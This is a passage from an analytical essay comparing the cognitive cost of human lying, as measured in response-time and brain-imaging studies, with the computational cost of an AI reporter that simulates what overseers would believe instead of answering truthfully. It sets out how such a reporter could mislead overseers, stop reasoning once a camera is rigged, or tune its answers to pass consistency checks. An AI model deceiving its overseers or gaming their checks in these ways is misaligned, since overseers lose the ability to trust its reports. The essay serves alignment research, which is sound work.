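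The two meta-analyses looked for different things, so both can be right. Later meta-analyses have not settled the question. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* found activity in the insula, two frontal regions and the supramarginal gyrus, which earlier work had linked to theory of mind. It left a direct comparison with theory-of-mind regions to future research. *Can fMRI discriminate between deception and false memory* (2019) compared liars with people who misremember, who also give wrong answers but don't know it. Deception produced more activity than false memory did in several areas, some frontal and some near the regions that people use to think about other minds.

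The most relevant brain region here is the temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the ear that is usually active when people work out what someone else believes, though it may have other functions. *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* (Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which the right junction was more active for lies than for truths only when the lies were harmful, which suggests a role in moral judgement. It also cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the same area made people less successful at deceiving. If the area mainly modelled the listener, one might have expected stimulation to help. In any case, greater activity on a scan does not show how much longer a lie takes to produce.

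### Deceiving someone with the truth

A person can deceive without saying anything false. For example, a general who expects the enemy to disbelieve him can announce exactly where he will attack. He has to model his listener carefully, but he doesn't have to invent a falsehood. Comparing him with an ordinary liar comes close to separating the effort of modelling the listener from the effort of replacing the truth.

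Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, built a game around this idea. The sender, inside a scanner, saw how much money each player would get from two options, red and blue. The receiver did not see these sums. The sender told the receiver that red or blue was "more profitable for you", then recorded which option they expected the receiver to choose. The receiver's choice determined the payment. Each sender played 90 games and was free to lie in any of them.

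The researchers classed a true message as honest if the sender expected the receiver to follow it, and as deceptive if not. Zheltyakova and colleagues later repeated the experiment and analysed data from 23 people. The average response times were:

| Study | Honest truth (ms) | Plain lie (ms) | Deceptive truth (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volz and colleagues | 2,453 | 2,618 | 2,611 |
| Zheltyakova and colleagues | 2,565 | 2,817 | 3,091 |

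In both studies deceptive truths were slower than honest ones. In the first study they took about as long as plain lies, and in the second the apparent difference between deceptive truths and plain lies was not statistically reliable. Volz and colleagues attribute the delay to suppressing a truthful answer, but this does not easily explain the deceptive truths, because their senders gave the truthful answer. Zheltyakova and colleagues offer a better explanation, that the load comes from the intention to deceive, whether the message is true or false. In both studies the right temporo-parietal junction was more active during both kinds of deception than during honest messages.

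This is the best evidence for the second premise. It is tempting to conclude that the listener model accounts for nearly the whole delay, but that does not follow. Suppose that, compared with an honest message, a plain lie needs *a* milliseconds of extra thought about the receiver and *s* milliseconds to suppress the truth, while a deceptive truth needs *b* milliseconds of extra thought about the receiver. The first study then gives

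a + s = 2,618 − 2,453 = 165 and b = 2,611 − 2,453 = 158.

If *a* and *b* are equal, suppression takes only 7 ms, but the scans suggest that they are not. The temporo-parietal junction was more active on both sides of the brain for deceptive truths than for plain lies, and Volz and colleagues conclude that deceiving with the truth takes more thought about the other player. In that case, *a* is smaller than 158 and suppression takes more than 7 ms, possibly much more. *Deceptive but Not Honest Manipulative Actions Are Associated with Increased Interaction* also suggests that saying something false adds a separate mental load. In a similar game, two frontal regions interacted more strongly when players manipulated an opponent with a false statement, but not when they did so with a true one.

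The delay is also harder to interpret because the senders chose whether to lie. They sent false messages in 61% of the games in which the players' interests conflicted, but in only 25% of those in which both players did better with the same option. The games with conflicting interests were also slower overall, at 2,720 ms against 2,397 ms. Some of the delay may therefore come from weighing the money and deciding what to do, which the measured times included.

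The label "deceptive truth" is also uncertain. When both players do better with the same option, a sender gains nothing by telling the truth and hoping for disbelief. Yet 32% of the true messages in these games fell into the deceptive class. Some of these senders may have expected the receiver to distrust them, or lost track of the game. Expecting distrust would still involve thinking about the receiver, but without any intention to deceive.

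### Lies with nobody to convince

Most of the experiments behind the average delay of 115 ms had no such opponent. Participants typically pressed "yes" or "no" on a computer, so they didn't have to consider what a listener already knew or would find plausible. If modelling a listener caused most of the extra effort of lying, most of the delay should disappear in these tasks, but researchers measure it most reliably in them.

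One could object that pressing buttons as instructed isn't really lying. Geven, Ben‐Shakhar and colleagues (2018), in *Memory‐Based Deception Detection*, addressed part of this objection with 433 students who took an online trivia quiz. Two of the ten questions were so obscure that almost nobody could answer them without looking them up, and a perfect score earned a reward. The researchers told some students to cheat and gave the others only the opportunity. Of the 237 students they could classify in the second group, 175 cheated.

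All the students then took a Concealed Information Test, in which they had to deny recognising the answers to the quiz. The final analysis included 107 students who had been told to cheat and 142 who had chosen to cheat. Both groups were slower to deny recognising answers they had looked up than unfamiliar ones. So the delay does not depend on being told to cheat, although both groups were still told to make the denials. Neither group had a listener, because the students sat at their own computers and pressed keys.

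In tasks like these, almost all of the delay must come from something other than modelling the listener. The leading candidate is suppressing the truth, and the 53 to 94 ms from the two-colour squares is a rough guide to how long that takes. But suppression probably doesn't account for the whole delay, because other steps in these tasks, such as choosing a lie, also take time.

A defender of the second premise could reply that participants may imagine a listener, such as an examiner who will read the results, and that experimenters sometimes ask them to appear innocent. But then encouraging participants to lie convincingly should widen the gap in response time between lies and truths, and Suchotzki and colleagues found a smaller gap when participants were encouraged to do so. This is only weak evidence against an imagined examiner, since participants may have slowed their true answers on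 purpose.

Lying to a live opponent also doesn't obviously add a larger percentage to the time a task takes. Plain lies took 7% longer than honest messages in Volz and colleagues' game and 10% longer in the replication. In the computer tasks without added load that Verschuere and colleagues analysed, lies took 18% longer. The tasks are too different for the gap between these percentages to measure the effect of modelling the listener. In the game, senders spend time reading a table of payments whether or not they lie, which makes the percentages smaller.

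### Honest speakers have listeners too

Computer tasks also remove the listener from honest answers, but outside the laboratory honest people think about their listeners all the time. Anna, who tells the buyer that her car has been in a crash, may realise that "yes" will make him imagine a bent frame. She has to decide whether to mention the garage, how much detail would reassure him, and whether too much would sound defensive. If she does as much of this as Boris, modelling the listener adds nothing to the difference in cognitive load between them, even if it takes a lot of work.

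According to the philosopher Paul Grice, cooperative speakers give enough information but not too much, say what is true, stay relevant, and speak clearly. Only the requirement of truth separates honesty from lying. To meet the others, a speaker has to judge what the listener already knows and wants to find out. In the communication researcher Steven McCornack's original information manipulation theory, people deceive by covertly violating one or more of these four requirements. Leaving out the crash, or answering a different question, can mislead the buyer just as a false "no" can.

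McCornack and colleagues went further in Information Manipulation Theory 2 (2014), which holds that speakers look for a quick and easy solution to a conversational problem. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* explains that speakers consider how much mental effort each possible response would take. Everyday lies are often the easy solution when the truth would cause trouble. McCornack and colleagues argue that models of deception overestimate the mental work of lying. If they are right, liars solve conversational problems as other speakers do, without the extra effort of a special listener model.

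In *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling*, Burgoon (2015) accepts much of this picture but rejects the conclusion. She lists thirteen factors that can raise, lower or reverse the difference in effort between lying and telling the truth. In some of her examples, lying is easier. A doctor may find it harder to tell a dying patient the truth than to invent some hope. A conscientious witness asked about events long ago has to search her memory, while a liar can borrow details from something similar. An innocent employee asked who might have stolen the money may give the question serious thought, while a guilty one can easily offer an opinion.

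Other factors apply to liars and honest speakers alike. In any conversation, both have to work out what kind of occasion it is, present themselves suitably, interpret the other person's reactions and take turns. High stakes can make an innocent suspect try as hard as a guilty one to be believed. Burgoon cites a meta-analysis in which strong motivation affected liars and honest speakers equally.

She found that people who took part in a mock theft reported the least mental load when they communicated by text and the most when they used an unfamiliar audio system. Face-to-face conversation made them the most aroused and the most careful about their behaviour. If tracking a listener were the main burden, face-to-face conversation should also have taken the most mental effort, because the other person's reactions are all in view. Novelty apparently mattered more than the amount of information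 about the listener.

A listener can also make lying easier. Burgoon and her colleagues found that dialogue was harder for deceivers than monologue at first, but became easier as they settled into the exchange and adapted to feedback. In some of her interviews, people first gave halting, improbable answers to unexpected questions, and unsuspecting interviewers then helped them reach an acceptable explanation. A friend knows more facts that could expose a lie than a stranger does, but the liar also knows what the friend will believe. People who deceived friends managed their performance better over time than people who deceived strangers.

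Burgoon still maintains that lying takes more mental work, all else being equal. Her list of a liar's tasks resembles the steps in ADCAT but also includes judging how suspicious the listener is. She considers it a "serious overstatement" to explain all the differences through memory and information processing, as she thinks McCornack and colleagues do. She also distinguishes the work the brain does from the effort a person notices. Practised speakers do much of this work automatically, so a lie can activate additional brain regions without feeling harder.

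A second reply comes from the sender-receiver game. Its honest senders faced the same opponent and the same payments, and they also had to predict what the receiver would do, yet they responded faster. Their 2,453 ms already included any time spent modelling the receiver, so the extra 165 ms for a plain lie cannot be the whole effect of having a listener. At most, it includes the additional modelling that deception requires.

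Brain scans of people thinking about social situations also suggest that honesty and deception both involve some of this work. Lissek, Peters and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperation and Deception Recruit Different Subsets of the Theory-of-Mind Network*, showed volunteers cartoons in which characters cooperated with or deceived one another. Reasoning about both kinds of scene engaged the theory-of-mind network, but not identical parts of it. Because the volunteers watched rather than spoke, the study can't show whether honest or deceptive speakers do more of this work.

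### Measuring the listener's share

Modelling the listener probably adds almost nothing to the delay when people lie to a computer. When they lie to a person who might see through the lie, it could account for a little of the delay or most of it, and no existing experiment narrows this range much. The second premise therefore has its best support in a game with two small samples and freely chosen lies, and little support in the much larger body of work that first established the delay.

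A factorial experiment, which varies two things independently, could separate the mental effort of lying from that of modelling the listener. *Neural correlates of deception in social contexts in normally developing children* used this kind of design in a scanner, crossing deceptive and truthful replies with social and less social settings. A version that measures response times could ask adults to describe a coloured card to a partner who has seen part of it, with the visible part changing from trial to trial. A random cue would determine whether the speaker lies or tells the truth, so speakers could not choose when to lie. In half the trials, the answer would have to fit what the partner had seen. In the other half, a computer would only record it. Every trial would need the same number of acceptable answers, because differences in the time spent choosing would distort the result.

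The listener's contribution to the cost of lying would then be

(lie − truth, with a partner) − (lie − truth, with a computer).

If lies took 160 ms longer than truths with a partner and 100 ms longer with a computer, the additional listener modelling would account for 60 of the 160 ms. This subtraction removes the listener modelling that honest speakers also do.

To test the argument about machines, the experiment would need a third kind of speaker, in Clara's position. She would not see the card and would have to give the answer her partner expected, based only on what the partner had seen. Unlike Boris's response time, hers would not include the effects of a conflict with the truth or a decision to lie. Comparing her time with the honest speaker's would be the human counterpart of comparing a human simulator with a direct translator, and she could turn out to be faster than the honest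 speaker.

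## Looking up the answer versus simulating the overseer

Comparing Clara with an honest speaker would take a new experiment, but researchers have already compared the corresponding AI reporters in theory. The argument's third premise, that telling overseers what they would believe takes extra work, depends on this comparison. Christiano and colleagues explain why one might expect the premise to hold, then construct cases in which it is false.

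### What each reporter computes

A Bayes net stores how likely each fact is, given the facts that point to it. Suppose one used car in ten has crashed, and half of the crashed cars have new paint, as do one in twenty of the others. If the net's arrow runs from crash to paint, we can read off the chance that a crashed car has new paint, but we have to calculate the chance that a car with new paint has crashed. Out of 1,000 cars, 50 of the 100 that crashed have new paint, as do 45 of the 900 that didn't. A buyer who sees new paint should therefore put the chance of a crash at 50 / 95, or about 53%.

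Inferring unobserved facts from observed ones can take a great deal of computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion possible combinations, and any of them might explain what someone has seen.

The predictor runs inference on a large scale when it forecasts the video. A direct translator starts from the probabilities the predictor has inferred. For each node in the human's net that matters to the question, it applies a function to some of the predictor's nodes. A human simulator uses only the forecast video and the actions, and runs inference again, this time in the human's net.

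An earlier post that the 2021 report replaced, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, writes the two methods as formulas. In slightly simplified form, for a question q and a video v, they are

honest answer = Answer(q, c(P′(events | v)))

simulated answer = Answer(q, P(events | v)).

Here P′ is the predictor's probability distribution over what happened, in its own terms, and P is the human's. The function c translates the predictor's terms into human ones, and Answer turns a picture of events in human terms into words. Both formulas end by applying Answer, and the predictor computes P′ whichever reporter is attached to it. The only difference in the work required is that one reporter translates with c and the other infers P from the video.

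### Charging for computing time

To make training prefer the faster reporter, developers could add its computing time to the loss:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × computing time.

λ sets how much time counts in the loss. If the judges make no mistakes, the faster reporter wins however small λ is. If the labels contain errors that a simulator can predict, the translator must be faster by some margin to win. For example, if those errors make the translator's loss on the answers 0.01 higher than the simulator's and λ is 0.1 per second, the translator must be more than 0.1 seconds faster. A larger λ reduces this margin but also pushes every reporter harder toward skipping work and answering badly.

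The translator's advantage should be clearest when it answers only one question. It then needs only the nodes that concern the diamond, while a human simulator still has to reason about the whole situation. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the time per question.

The penalty works only if the reporter's weights affect how long it runs. In an ordinary network they don't, so developers would have to build a reporter that can stop early.

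### The predictor size at which the cheaper reporter changes

Looking up an answer can take much more work than finding a single entry in a list. Christiano and colleagues point out that with 10¹³ nodes in the predictor, almost any question might require looking at a great many of them. Even if each node takes very little work, the total can be large, and it may keep growing as developers build larger predictors, while the human's net stays the same size. If simulating a person takes a fixed amount of work, looking up the answer will take more work than the simulation once the predictor is large enough.

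The direct translator is cheaper when

f × N × w < S,

where N is the number of nodes in the predictor, f is the share of them that the translator has to read for one question, w is the number of steps per node, and S is the number of steps needed to simulate the human. The cheaper reporter changes at

N = S / (f × w).

No one has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the predictor has 10¹³ nodes and the translator reads one in every 10,000, taking one step per read. The translator then takes 10⁹ steps. Suppose also that the human's net has 10⁷ nodes and that inference visits each one 1,000 times, taking one step per visit. Inference then takes 10¹⁰ steps.

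| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator (steps) | Human simulator (steps) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | Translator |
| 10¹³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | Translator |
| 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | Equal |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁰ | Simulator |

With these numbers, honest reporting takes a tenth as much computation as simulating the human at 10¹³ nodes, but ten times as much at 10¹⁵. If simulating the human took only 10⁸ steps, the two would take equal computation at 10¹² nodes, and simulation would take less at 10¹³.

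Christiano and colleagues give a more concrete example using the Game of Life, mathematician John Conway's simulated world in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules. Their predictor tracks individual cells. Their imaginary humans see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. To check whether an object is at a certain place, the translator has to match every cell in the object's pattern, so a pattern with 100 times as many cells takes 100 times as much work.

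The human simulator has to check which histories of objects fit the counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that the counts become coarser as the objects become larger, so this work grows more slowly than the number of cells. If it grew with the square root, a hundredfold increase in cells would increase the work only tenfold. The simulator would then need less work than the other reporter once the objects were large enough. But the analysis compares only rates of growth, so it doesn't show how large the objects would have to be. It also leaves out the number of possible histories each reporter has to go through.

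The translator's work need not grow in proportion to the predictor's size. If the predictor kept one node for whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator would need to read only that node, however large the predictor was. If the number of reads grew with the square root of the number of nodes, a predictor with 10¹³ nodes would require about 3 million reads. In the example above, the size at which the two reporters take equal work would then be 10²⁰ nodes instead of 10¹⁴.

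The predictor could also make answers hard to find. After publishing the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions to the vault problem. Its *ELK prize results* describes a predictor that stores a list of claims in some internal language, where a fact's position depends on which other facts the predictor detected and in what order. A translator would have to search this list before reading anything from it.

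Several counterexamples in the contest results suppose that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. The organisers wanted methods that work in every case, so they only needed this to be possible. They also accept that direct translation may be the fastest way to answer if the predictor is simple enough. Both are only possibilities, so a claim about the default also requires some idea of f and S in the networks that people actually train.

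### Reusing the predictor's work

A fixed value of S suits a reporter that copies an ordinary person's reasoning, but training may demand better reasoning. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault by hand, tries to fool other people, and then labels the case truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person might think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds that nobody has exploited them, and trusts the video. A reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong. To match the operator's label, a simulator has to reason better than the observer did, for instance by checking all 100 flaws.

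A simulator that tries to do the best possible inference in the human's net can use a lot of computation. The translator avoids much of this work because the predictor already had to identify the flaw to forecast a normal-looking video. A larger predictor may be harder to translate, but it has also done more inference that the translator can reuse.

In the example, suppose the simulator now takes one step for every 1,000 nodes in the predictor, while the translator still reads one node in 10,000. With 10¹³ nodes, the simulator takes 10¹⁰ steps and the translator 10⁹, as before. With 10¹⁵ nodes, they take 10¹² and 10¹¹. The translator takes a tenth as many steps at every size, so the predictor's size doesn't affect which reporter needs less computation.

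This advantage lasts only as long as the training questions reward the extra inference. If 10¹⁰ steps are enough to answer all of them correctly, a simulator that takes more steps has a longer computing time and no better answers. Its cost is then

S = the smaller of N / 1,000 and K,

where K is the number of steps that the hardest training question requires. With K = 10¹⁰, the cheaper reporter changes at 10¹⁴ nodes again. With harder questions and K = 10¹³, it would change at 10¹⁷.

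The hard questions that favour honesty are those that the predictor has already solved, that a simulator would need a lot of computation to solve from the video, and that the people labelling the data can still answer correctly. An encrypted message is an extreme example of a hard question that doesn't help. If recovering the text takes more computation than any system has, the predictor can't recover it either, so the translator has no result to reuse and both reporters fail.

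Christiano and colleagues have no reliable way to produce such questions. Still, they think this counterexample leaves much more hope than their earlier ones, because they cannot rule out a dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage. They would also accept a weaker result, in which translation is only a useful shortcut. The fastest reporter might then not always be honest, but it would contain a working translator, and they consider finding one the hardest part of the problem.

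The value of S also depends on which overseer the reporter has to simulate. Overseers who use AI assistants can understand more, so predicting their judgement may take more work. The Alignment Research Center accepts that a simulator of such overseers might be too slow to compete, but thinks that showing this would take a new argument. Developers may also want a model to learn about several overseers at once. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which still distinguishes between the two reporters, tells a language model during training how good the oversight is, in the hope that it will later answer as if to an ideal evaluator. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that S could be much smaller if the network already predicts people as part of its main task.

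### A liar pays for the truth first

The comparison between an honest person and a liar is less open, because a liar who knows the truth usually retrieves it before lying. In ADCAT, the buyer's question brings the crash to Boris's mind whether he wants it to or not. If t is the effort of retrieving the truth, s the effort of suppressing it, and m the effort of making up a plausible lie, then

Anna's effort = t

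Boris's effort = t + s + m.

Boris's effort includes all of Anna's, so it cannot be smaller. This comparison leaves out the extra work that honest speakers sometimes do, such as a doctor's search for words to give a patient bad news. Because of that work, lying can still be easier than telling the truth.

The two reporters aren't related in this way. Beyond the predictor's work they share, the translator takes f × N × w steps and the simulator takes S steps, and neither set of steps includes the other. The simulator does not translate the predictor's nodes, so, like Clara, it has no true answer to withhold. It may need more or less computation than the translator, and the definitions of the two reporters don't determine which.

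The predictor still uses computation to find the diamond, but this doesn't affect the comparison as long as the penalty covers only the reporter's own computation. Christiano and colleagues also consider a penalty that includes all the predictor's computation behind every value the reporter reads. This resembles attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a network and preferring the heads that branch off early.

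The idea is that the predictor computes the forecast video last, so a reporter that depends on the video should have to wait longest. Suppose that a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which later rips in view of the camera. A translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. A simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person will believe. The direct translator is then cheaper when

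computation up to the theft + f × N × w < computation up to the end of the video + S.

But a simulator can sometimes stop before the end of the video, because what a person will believe may become clear before the truth does. In another of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, leaving no clue that a person will ever find. The robber then steals the diamond only if the theft will go undetected. Once the predictor has predicted the rigging, the simulator can stop and answer that the diamond is safe, while the translator has to continue until it is clear whether the theft takes place.

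If the predictor needed 2 × 10¹² steps to reach the rigging and 5 × 10¹² to reach the theft, the simulator would save 3 × 10¹² steps, far more than the 10⁹ or 10¹⁰ steps in the earlier comparison. Training could select a reporter that stops early if doing so ever saved time on the training cases, where people's beliefs match what happened.

Contestants also proposed limiting how many of the predictor's internal values a reporter may read. According to the Alignment Research Center, this has the same problem when the reporter can choose which values to read, because it may need fewer of them to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true.

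A reporter that stops reasoning once it finds that the camera is rigged differs from a human liar even more than Clara does. Clara could have looked up her car's history, but when the reporter answers, nothing in the system has worked out whether the theft takes place. The predictor may never need to work it out, because the camera will show the same picture either way. Friedl and colleagues note that a fact hidden from the people asking may or may not be hidden from the system. Here it may be hidden from both, in which case the system misleads people without concealing anything it knows.

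### Staying consistent across many answers

Boris also has to remember what he told the buyer in case the buyer comes back, which gets harder the more he has said. A human simulator doesn't need to remember its earlier answers, because it can work them out again from the same video. It also infers the human's whole view of the situation at once, so its answers about one video should be consistent. Detailed questions might catch Boris in a contradiction, but the simulator would answer them with a coherent account in which the diamond never left the room.

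A simulator's answers about different videos may be less consistent with each other. Suppose that two attempts to rig the camera are nearly identical, but a person could notice only one of them. A simulator will report tampering in the case a person could notice and deny it in the other. Christiano and colleagues propose running the predictor on many inputs, checking the reporter's answers for such patterns, and adding a penalty for them to the loss.

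Their most detailed example involves a robber who will steal the diamond unless the vault prevents it. In some cases, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of the vault's plans include a step that looks harmless but can help corrupt the camera, such as repeatedly reading the same place in a computer's memory. The predictor accounts for this and assigns a 49% chance of tampering to plans that include the step. People notice the step but don't see its significance, so they still put the chance at 1%.

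With the step, the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond about half the time. A human simulator takes each of these videos and considers how a person would explain it. To a person, tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, so the simulator divides the 50% evenly between them. Over many cases, the reporters' answers give these probabilities:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both |
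|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | At most 0.5% |

The translator's answers include both events in about 0.5% of cases, the rate expected if the events were independent (49% × 1%). The same calculation for the simulator gives about 6% (25% × 25%), but its answers almost never include both events, because either one is enough to explain the video. Real events might not be independent, but the simulator would still make them look more negatively correlated than the translator does. Overseers can therefore penalise this correlation without knowing what happened in any single case.

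To avoid the penalty, a bad reporter might have to consider many other inputs before answering, because it would not know which ones the overseers will compare. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in computer science about a weak verifier who questions much more powerful "provers". A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question. Two provers who cannot communicate need answers that stay consistent whatever the verifier asks each of them, and in general they cannot find such answers even with an enormous amount of computation. Police question suspects in separate rooms for a similar reason. If a bad reporter needed this much computation to stay consistent, answering honestly could be the easiest way to pass the checks.

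The counterexample is a reporter that gives answers chosen to look consistent under the checks people can apply. It starts from the human simulator's answers, looks for suspicious correlations they would produce, and changes enough answers to cancel them. Most of this work depends on the human's net and does not grow with the predictor. The exception is finding out where people's expectations are wrong, such as how often a safe-looking diamond follows the harmless-looking step. The obvious way is to run the whole predictor on many inputs, which would take a lot of computation.

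A model of intermediate size could avoid that much computation. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the human's net has n nodes, the intermediate model has 2n, and the predictor has 10¹² × n. If the reporter runs the intermediate model 1,000 times at one step per node, it takes 2,000 × n steps. A translator that reads one predictor node in 10,000 takes 10⁸ × n steps, or 50,000 times as many. The cheat takes fewer steps in this example because the predictor is so much larger than the human's net and because a model only twice the size of that net is good enough to reveal people's errors.

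An honest reporter may not look the most consistent. People's expectations are systematically wrong in some ways, so truthful answers will sometimes violate them, while the cheating reporter can adjust its answers to fit the checks. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether this rules out the whole approach. They call their argument that cheating could take little computation "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still give honest translation a large advantage.

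## Practice, training and the cost a network has already paid

Even if honest reporting requires much less computation than lying, that helps honesty only if training favours whatever requires less computation, which is the argument's fourth premise. The closest human counterpart to training is practice, and psychologists have measured how much practice reduces the extra time it takes to lie.

### Practised lies

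If Boris tells every buyer that his car has never crashed, the twentieth lie should come more easily than the first. In *Learning to Lie*, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) tested whether practice makes all lies easier or only the practised ones. They gave 42 students a Sheffield Lie Test with 72 questions about what the students had done that day, such as whether they had drunk water.

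At first, everyone lied half the time. In a longer training phase, one group always lied about half of the questions, another group always told the truth about them, and a third group did each equally often. For the remaining questions, all three groups continued to lie half the time. The final phase returned to an even mix for every question. The gaps between lies and truths were:

| Questions | Group | Before (ms) | During training (ms) | After (ms) |
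|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for practice | Mostly lied | 111 | – | 24 |
| Used for practice | Even mix | 226 | – | 131 |
| Used for practice | Mostly told the truth | 189 | – | 269 |
| Others | Mostly lied | 222 | 53 | 180 |
| Others | Even mix | 148 | 145 | 171 |
| Others | Mostly told the truth | 163 | 239 | 127 |

While students were lying most of the time, even their lies about the other questions took only 53 ms longer than truths. The gap widened again as soon as lies and truths were equally common, possibly because people who lie on most trials rarely have to switch between rules. *When deception becomes easy*, a later paper on the effect of these proportions, examines task switching and people losing track of the instruction to lie.

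The groups still differed afterwards on the questions used for practice, and Van Bockstaele and colleagues conclude that practice has a lasting effect only on the specific lies that people have practised. The response times support this less strongly than they appear to, because the gap between lying and telling the truth shrank by 87 ms in the group that mostly lied and by 95 ms in the group with an even mix. In a direct test, the difference between the groups' changes was significant for errors but not for response times.

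Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, used more intensive practice. Their 48 participants saw their own name, birth date and home town, mixed with others that meant nothing to them. They pressed one key for "self" and another for "other", once honestly and once while pretending to be someone else, in either order. All three groups later repeated the task. Before doing so, one group did something unrelated, and a second heard that slow answers could give away their lies and tried to speed up. The third received the same instruction and also did 360 practice trials.

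The gap did not change reliably in the first group. Instruction alone reduced it from 112 to 63 ms, and instruction with practice reduced it from 109 to 16 ms, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About half of the improvement in the practice group could therefore have come from trying harder. Each of the six items also came up about 45 times in practice and again in the final test, so people may have learned which key to press for each item, which would make those lies faster without making new ones easier.

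Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues later tested whether practising a different task reduces the extra time lying takes, in *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* (2021). Some participants practised pressing the key on the opposite side from a stimulus, which requires overriding an automatic response. Their gap between lies and truths then fell from 584 to 392 ms. In people who did nothing between the two lie tests, it fell from 539 to 418 ms, a change that could be due to chance. So practice at overriding one kind of automatic response may make it easier to override another. But the participants did not practise lying between the tests, so the study can't show whether practised liars get faster at new lies. The better test of that is the students' performance on the other questions in the Ghent experiment, which showed no lasting benefit.

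People seem to practise overriding the truth in these tasks, which Clara doesn't have to do. She would need to practise predicting buyers, and this would help her with a new buyer only if she had learned something general about what buyers believe.

### Paying in advance

Amortisation means paying for a computation during training so that it is cheap each time it is used. A child who memorises the multiplication table does a lot of work once and then very little for each product. Averaged over all the answers, the cost is

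cost per answer = cost of training / number of answers + cost of each use.

Suppose a computer needs a million steps to solve each of 10,000 problems. Solving them all and storing the answers takes 10¹⁰ steps. If looking up a stored answer takes 10 steps, then after a billion lookups the computer has used an average of 20 steps per answer, 10 for solving and storing and 10 for the lookup.

A stored table doesn't help with problems outside it, just as the Ghent students' practice gave them no lasting help with other questions. A neural network can handle new problems because its weights can hold a method that applies to many cases. If a network has learned how buyers judge used cars, it may be able to predict what a buyer would think of a car that wasn't in its training data.

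During training, a direct translator can learn shortcuts for putting the predictor's knowledge into words, and a human simulator can learn them for predicting an overseer's beliefs. So the effort a person would need to imagine those beliefs is a poor guide to how much computation a trained network needs for each answer.

### The same arithmetic for every answer

People can respond as soon as they have an answer, so psychologists can measure the delay when they lie. An ordinary language model runs through all its layers before it produces each token. A model with 10 billion weights does roughly 20 billion multiplications and additions per token, whether the token is "yes" or "no". Some models use only some of their weights for each token, but usually the same number each time. A longer conversation adds work, whether or not the next answer is true.

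Within a forward pass, one method can still need fewer layers or weights than another, but ordinary training does not reward it for this. The loss depends on the outputs, so two methods that always give the same answers have the same loss, even if one has its answer ready after 20 layers and the other after 60.

When the two reporters give identical answers in training, which one the network learns may depend on its starting point, or on how easily small changes to the weights lead to one or the other. Neither factor necessarily favours the reporter with the shorter computation.

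### The extra cost of a second use

Christiano pointed out in 2021 that a network that already predicts people for its main task can reuse that ability to answer as they would, but may have to develop something new to translate its own knowledge into language. The relevant quantity is therefore the extra resources needed to add a reporter to a network that can already do its main task.

Let S again be the number of steps needed to simulate the human and T the number needed to translate. If the main task already does a share r of the simulation, and none of the translation, the simulator adds less work when

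(1 − r) × S < T.

In the earlier example with 10¹³ nodes, simulation took 10¹⁰ steps and translation took 10⁹. Simulation adds fewer steps than translation if the main task already does more than 90% of the simulation. If it does 99%, simulation adds only 10⁸ steps, a tenth of what translation adds, although simulation still takes ten times as many steps in total.

A language model's weights may already contain a lot about what people believe, which saves new learning, but the model still needs computational steps to apply that knowledge to a particular question. It can skip those steps if it has already computed the result. When a model predicts how a person would continue a text, for example, it may have to work out what that person believes anyway, and it can then reuse the result.

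The vault's predictor, by contrast, forecasts video, and a good forecast of a room containing only a diamond does not depend on what the overseers think. Christiano's point is therefore much stronger for a model trained on human text than for a network trained only on vault footage.

Christiano also compared the two methods by the number of bits needed to specify them. In his illustration, a model of the world takes a trillion bits. Reading off what a person would answer takes another 1,000, and translating honestly takes another 10,000. The two complete systems differ in size by less than a millionth of one per cent. But under a simplicity prior that halves a method's probability for each extra bit, the simulator starts out 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the honest translator.

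*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with Christiano, examines where this difference comes from. It describes two hypothetical systems that share a model of the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and differ only in the last step. The honest system has to connect the question's words to its own internal statements. The mimicking system treats the question as a string of characters and looks for a conclusion of the form "the human answers A to question Q", so it never has to connect the words to anything else.

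The translator may be able to reuse the human model too, since a model of people who speak a language contains a lot of information about that language. According to the post, it is very plausible that this makes up the difference in complexity, but it might not in two cases. If the network represents people as collections of neurons, the translator may have no easy way to extract what their words mean. If it represents how people reason, including their mistakes, the simplest way to reuse their language may be to copy the mistakes as well, and the supposed translator would then give the same answers as the simulator.

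Reuse therefore doesn't always favour the simulator, but it means we should compare how much new learning each answer requires rather than how much total work. A truthful answer could take less work than a simulated one for a system built from scratch, but more new learning for a system that already predicts people.

### One wrong label in twenty

Predictable mistakes by overseers give the human simulator the lower loss, and even a few of them can matter a lot.

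Suppose that overseers label 1,000 yes-or-no answers about used cars and get 50 wrong, always because a good repair has hidden a crash. A direct translator gives 99% probability to the truth each time. A human simulator gives 99% to whatever the overseers will say. A common loss for such answers is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label. It is 0.01 when the network gave the label 99% and 4.61 when it gave the label 1%. The average losses are

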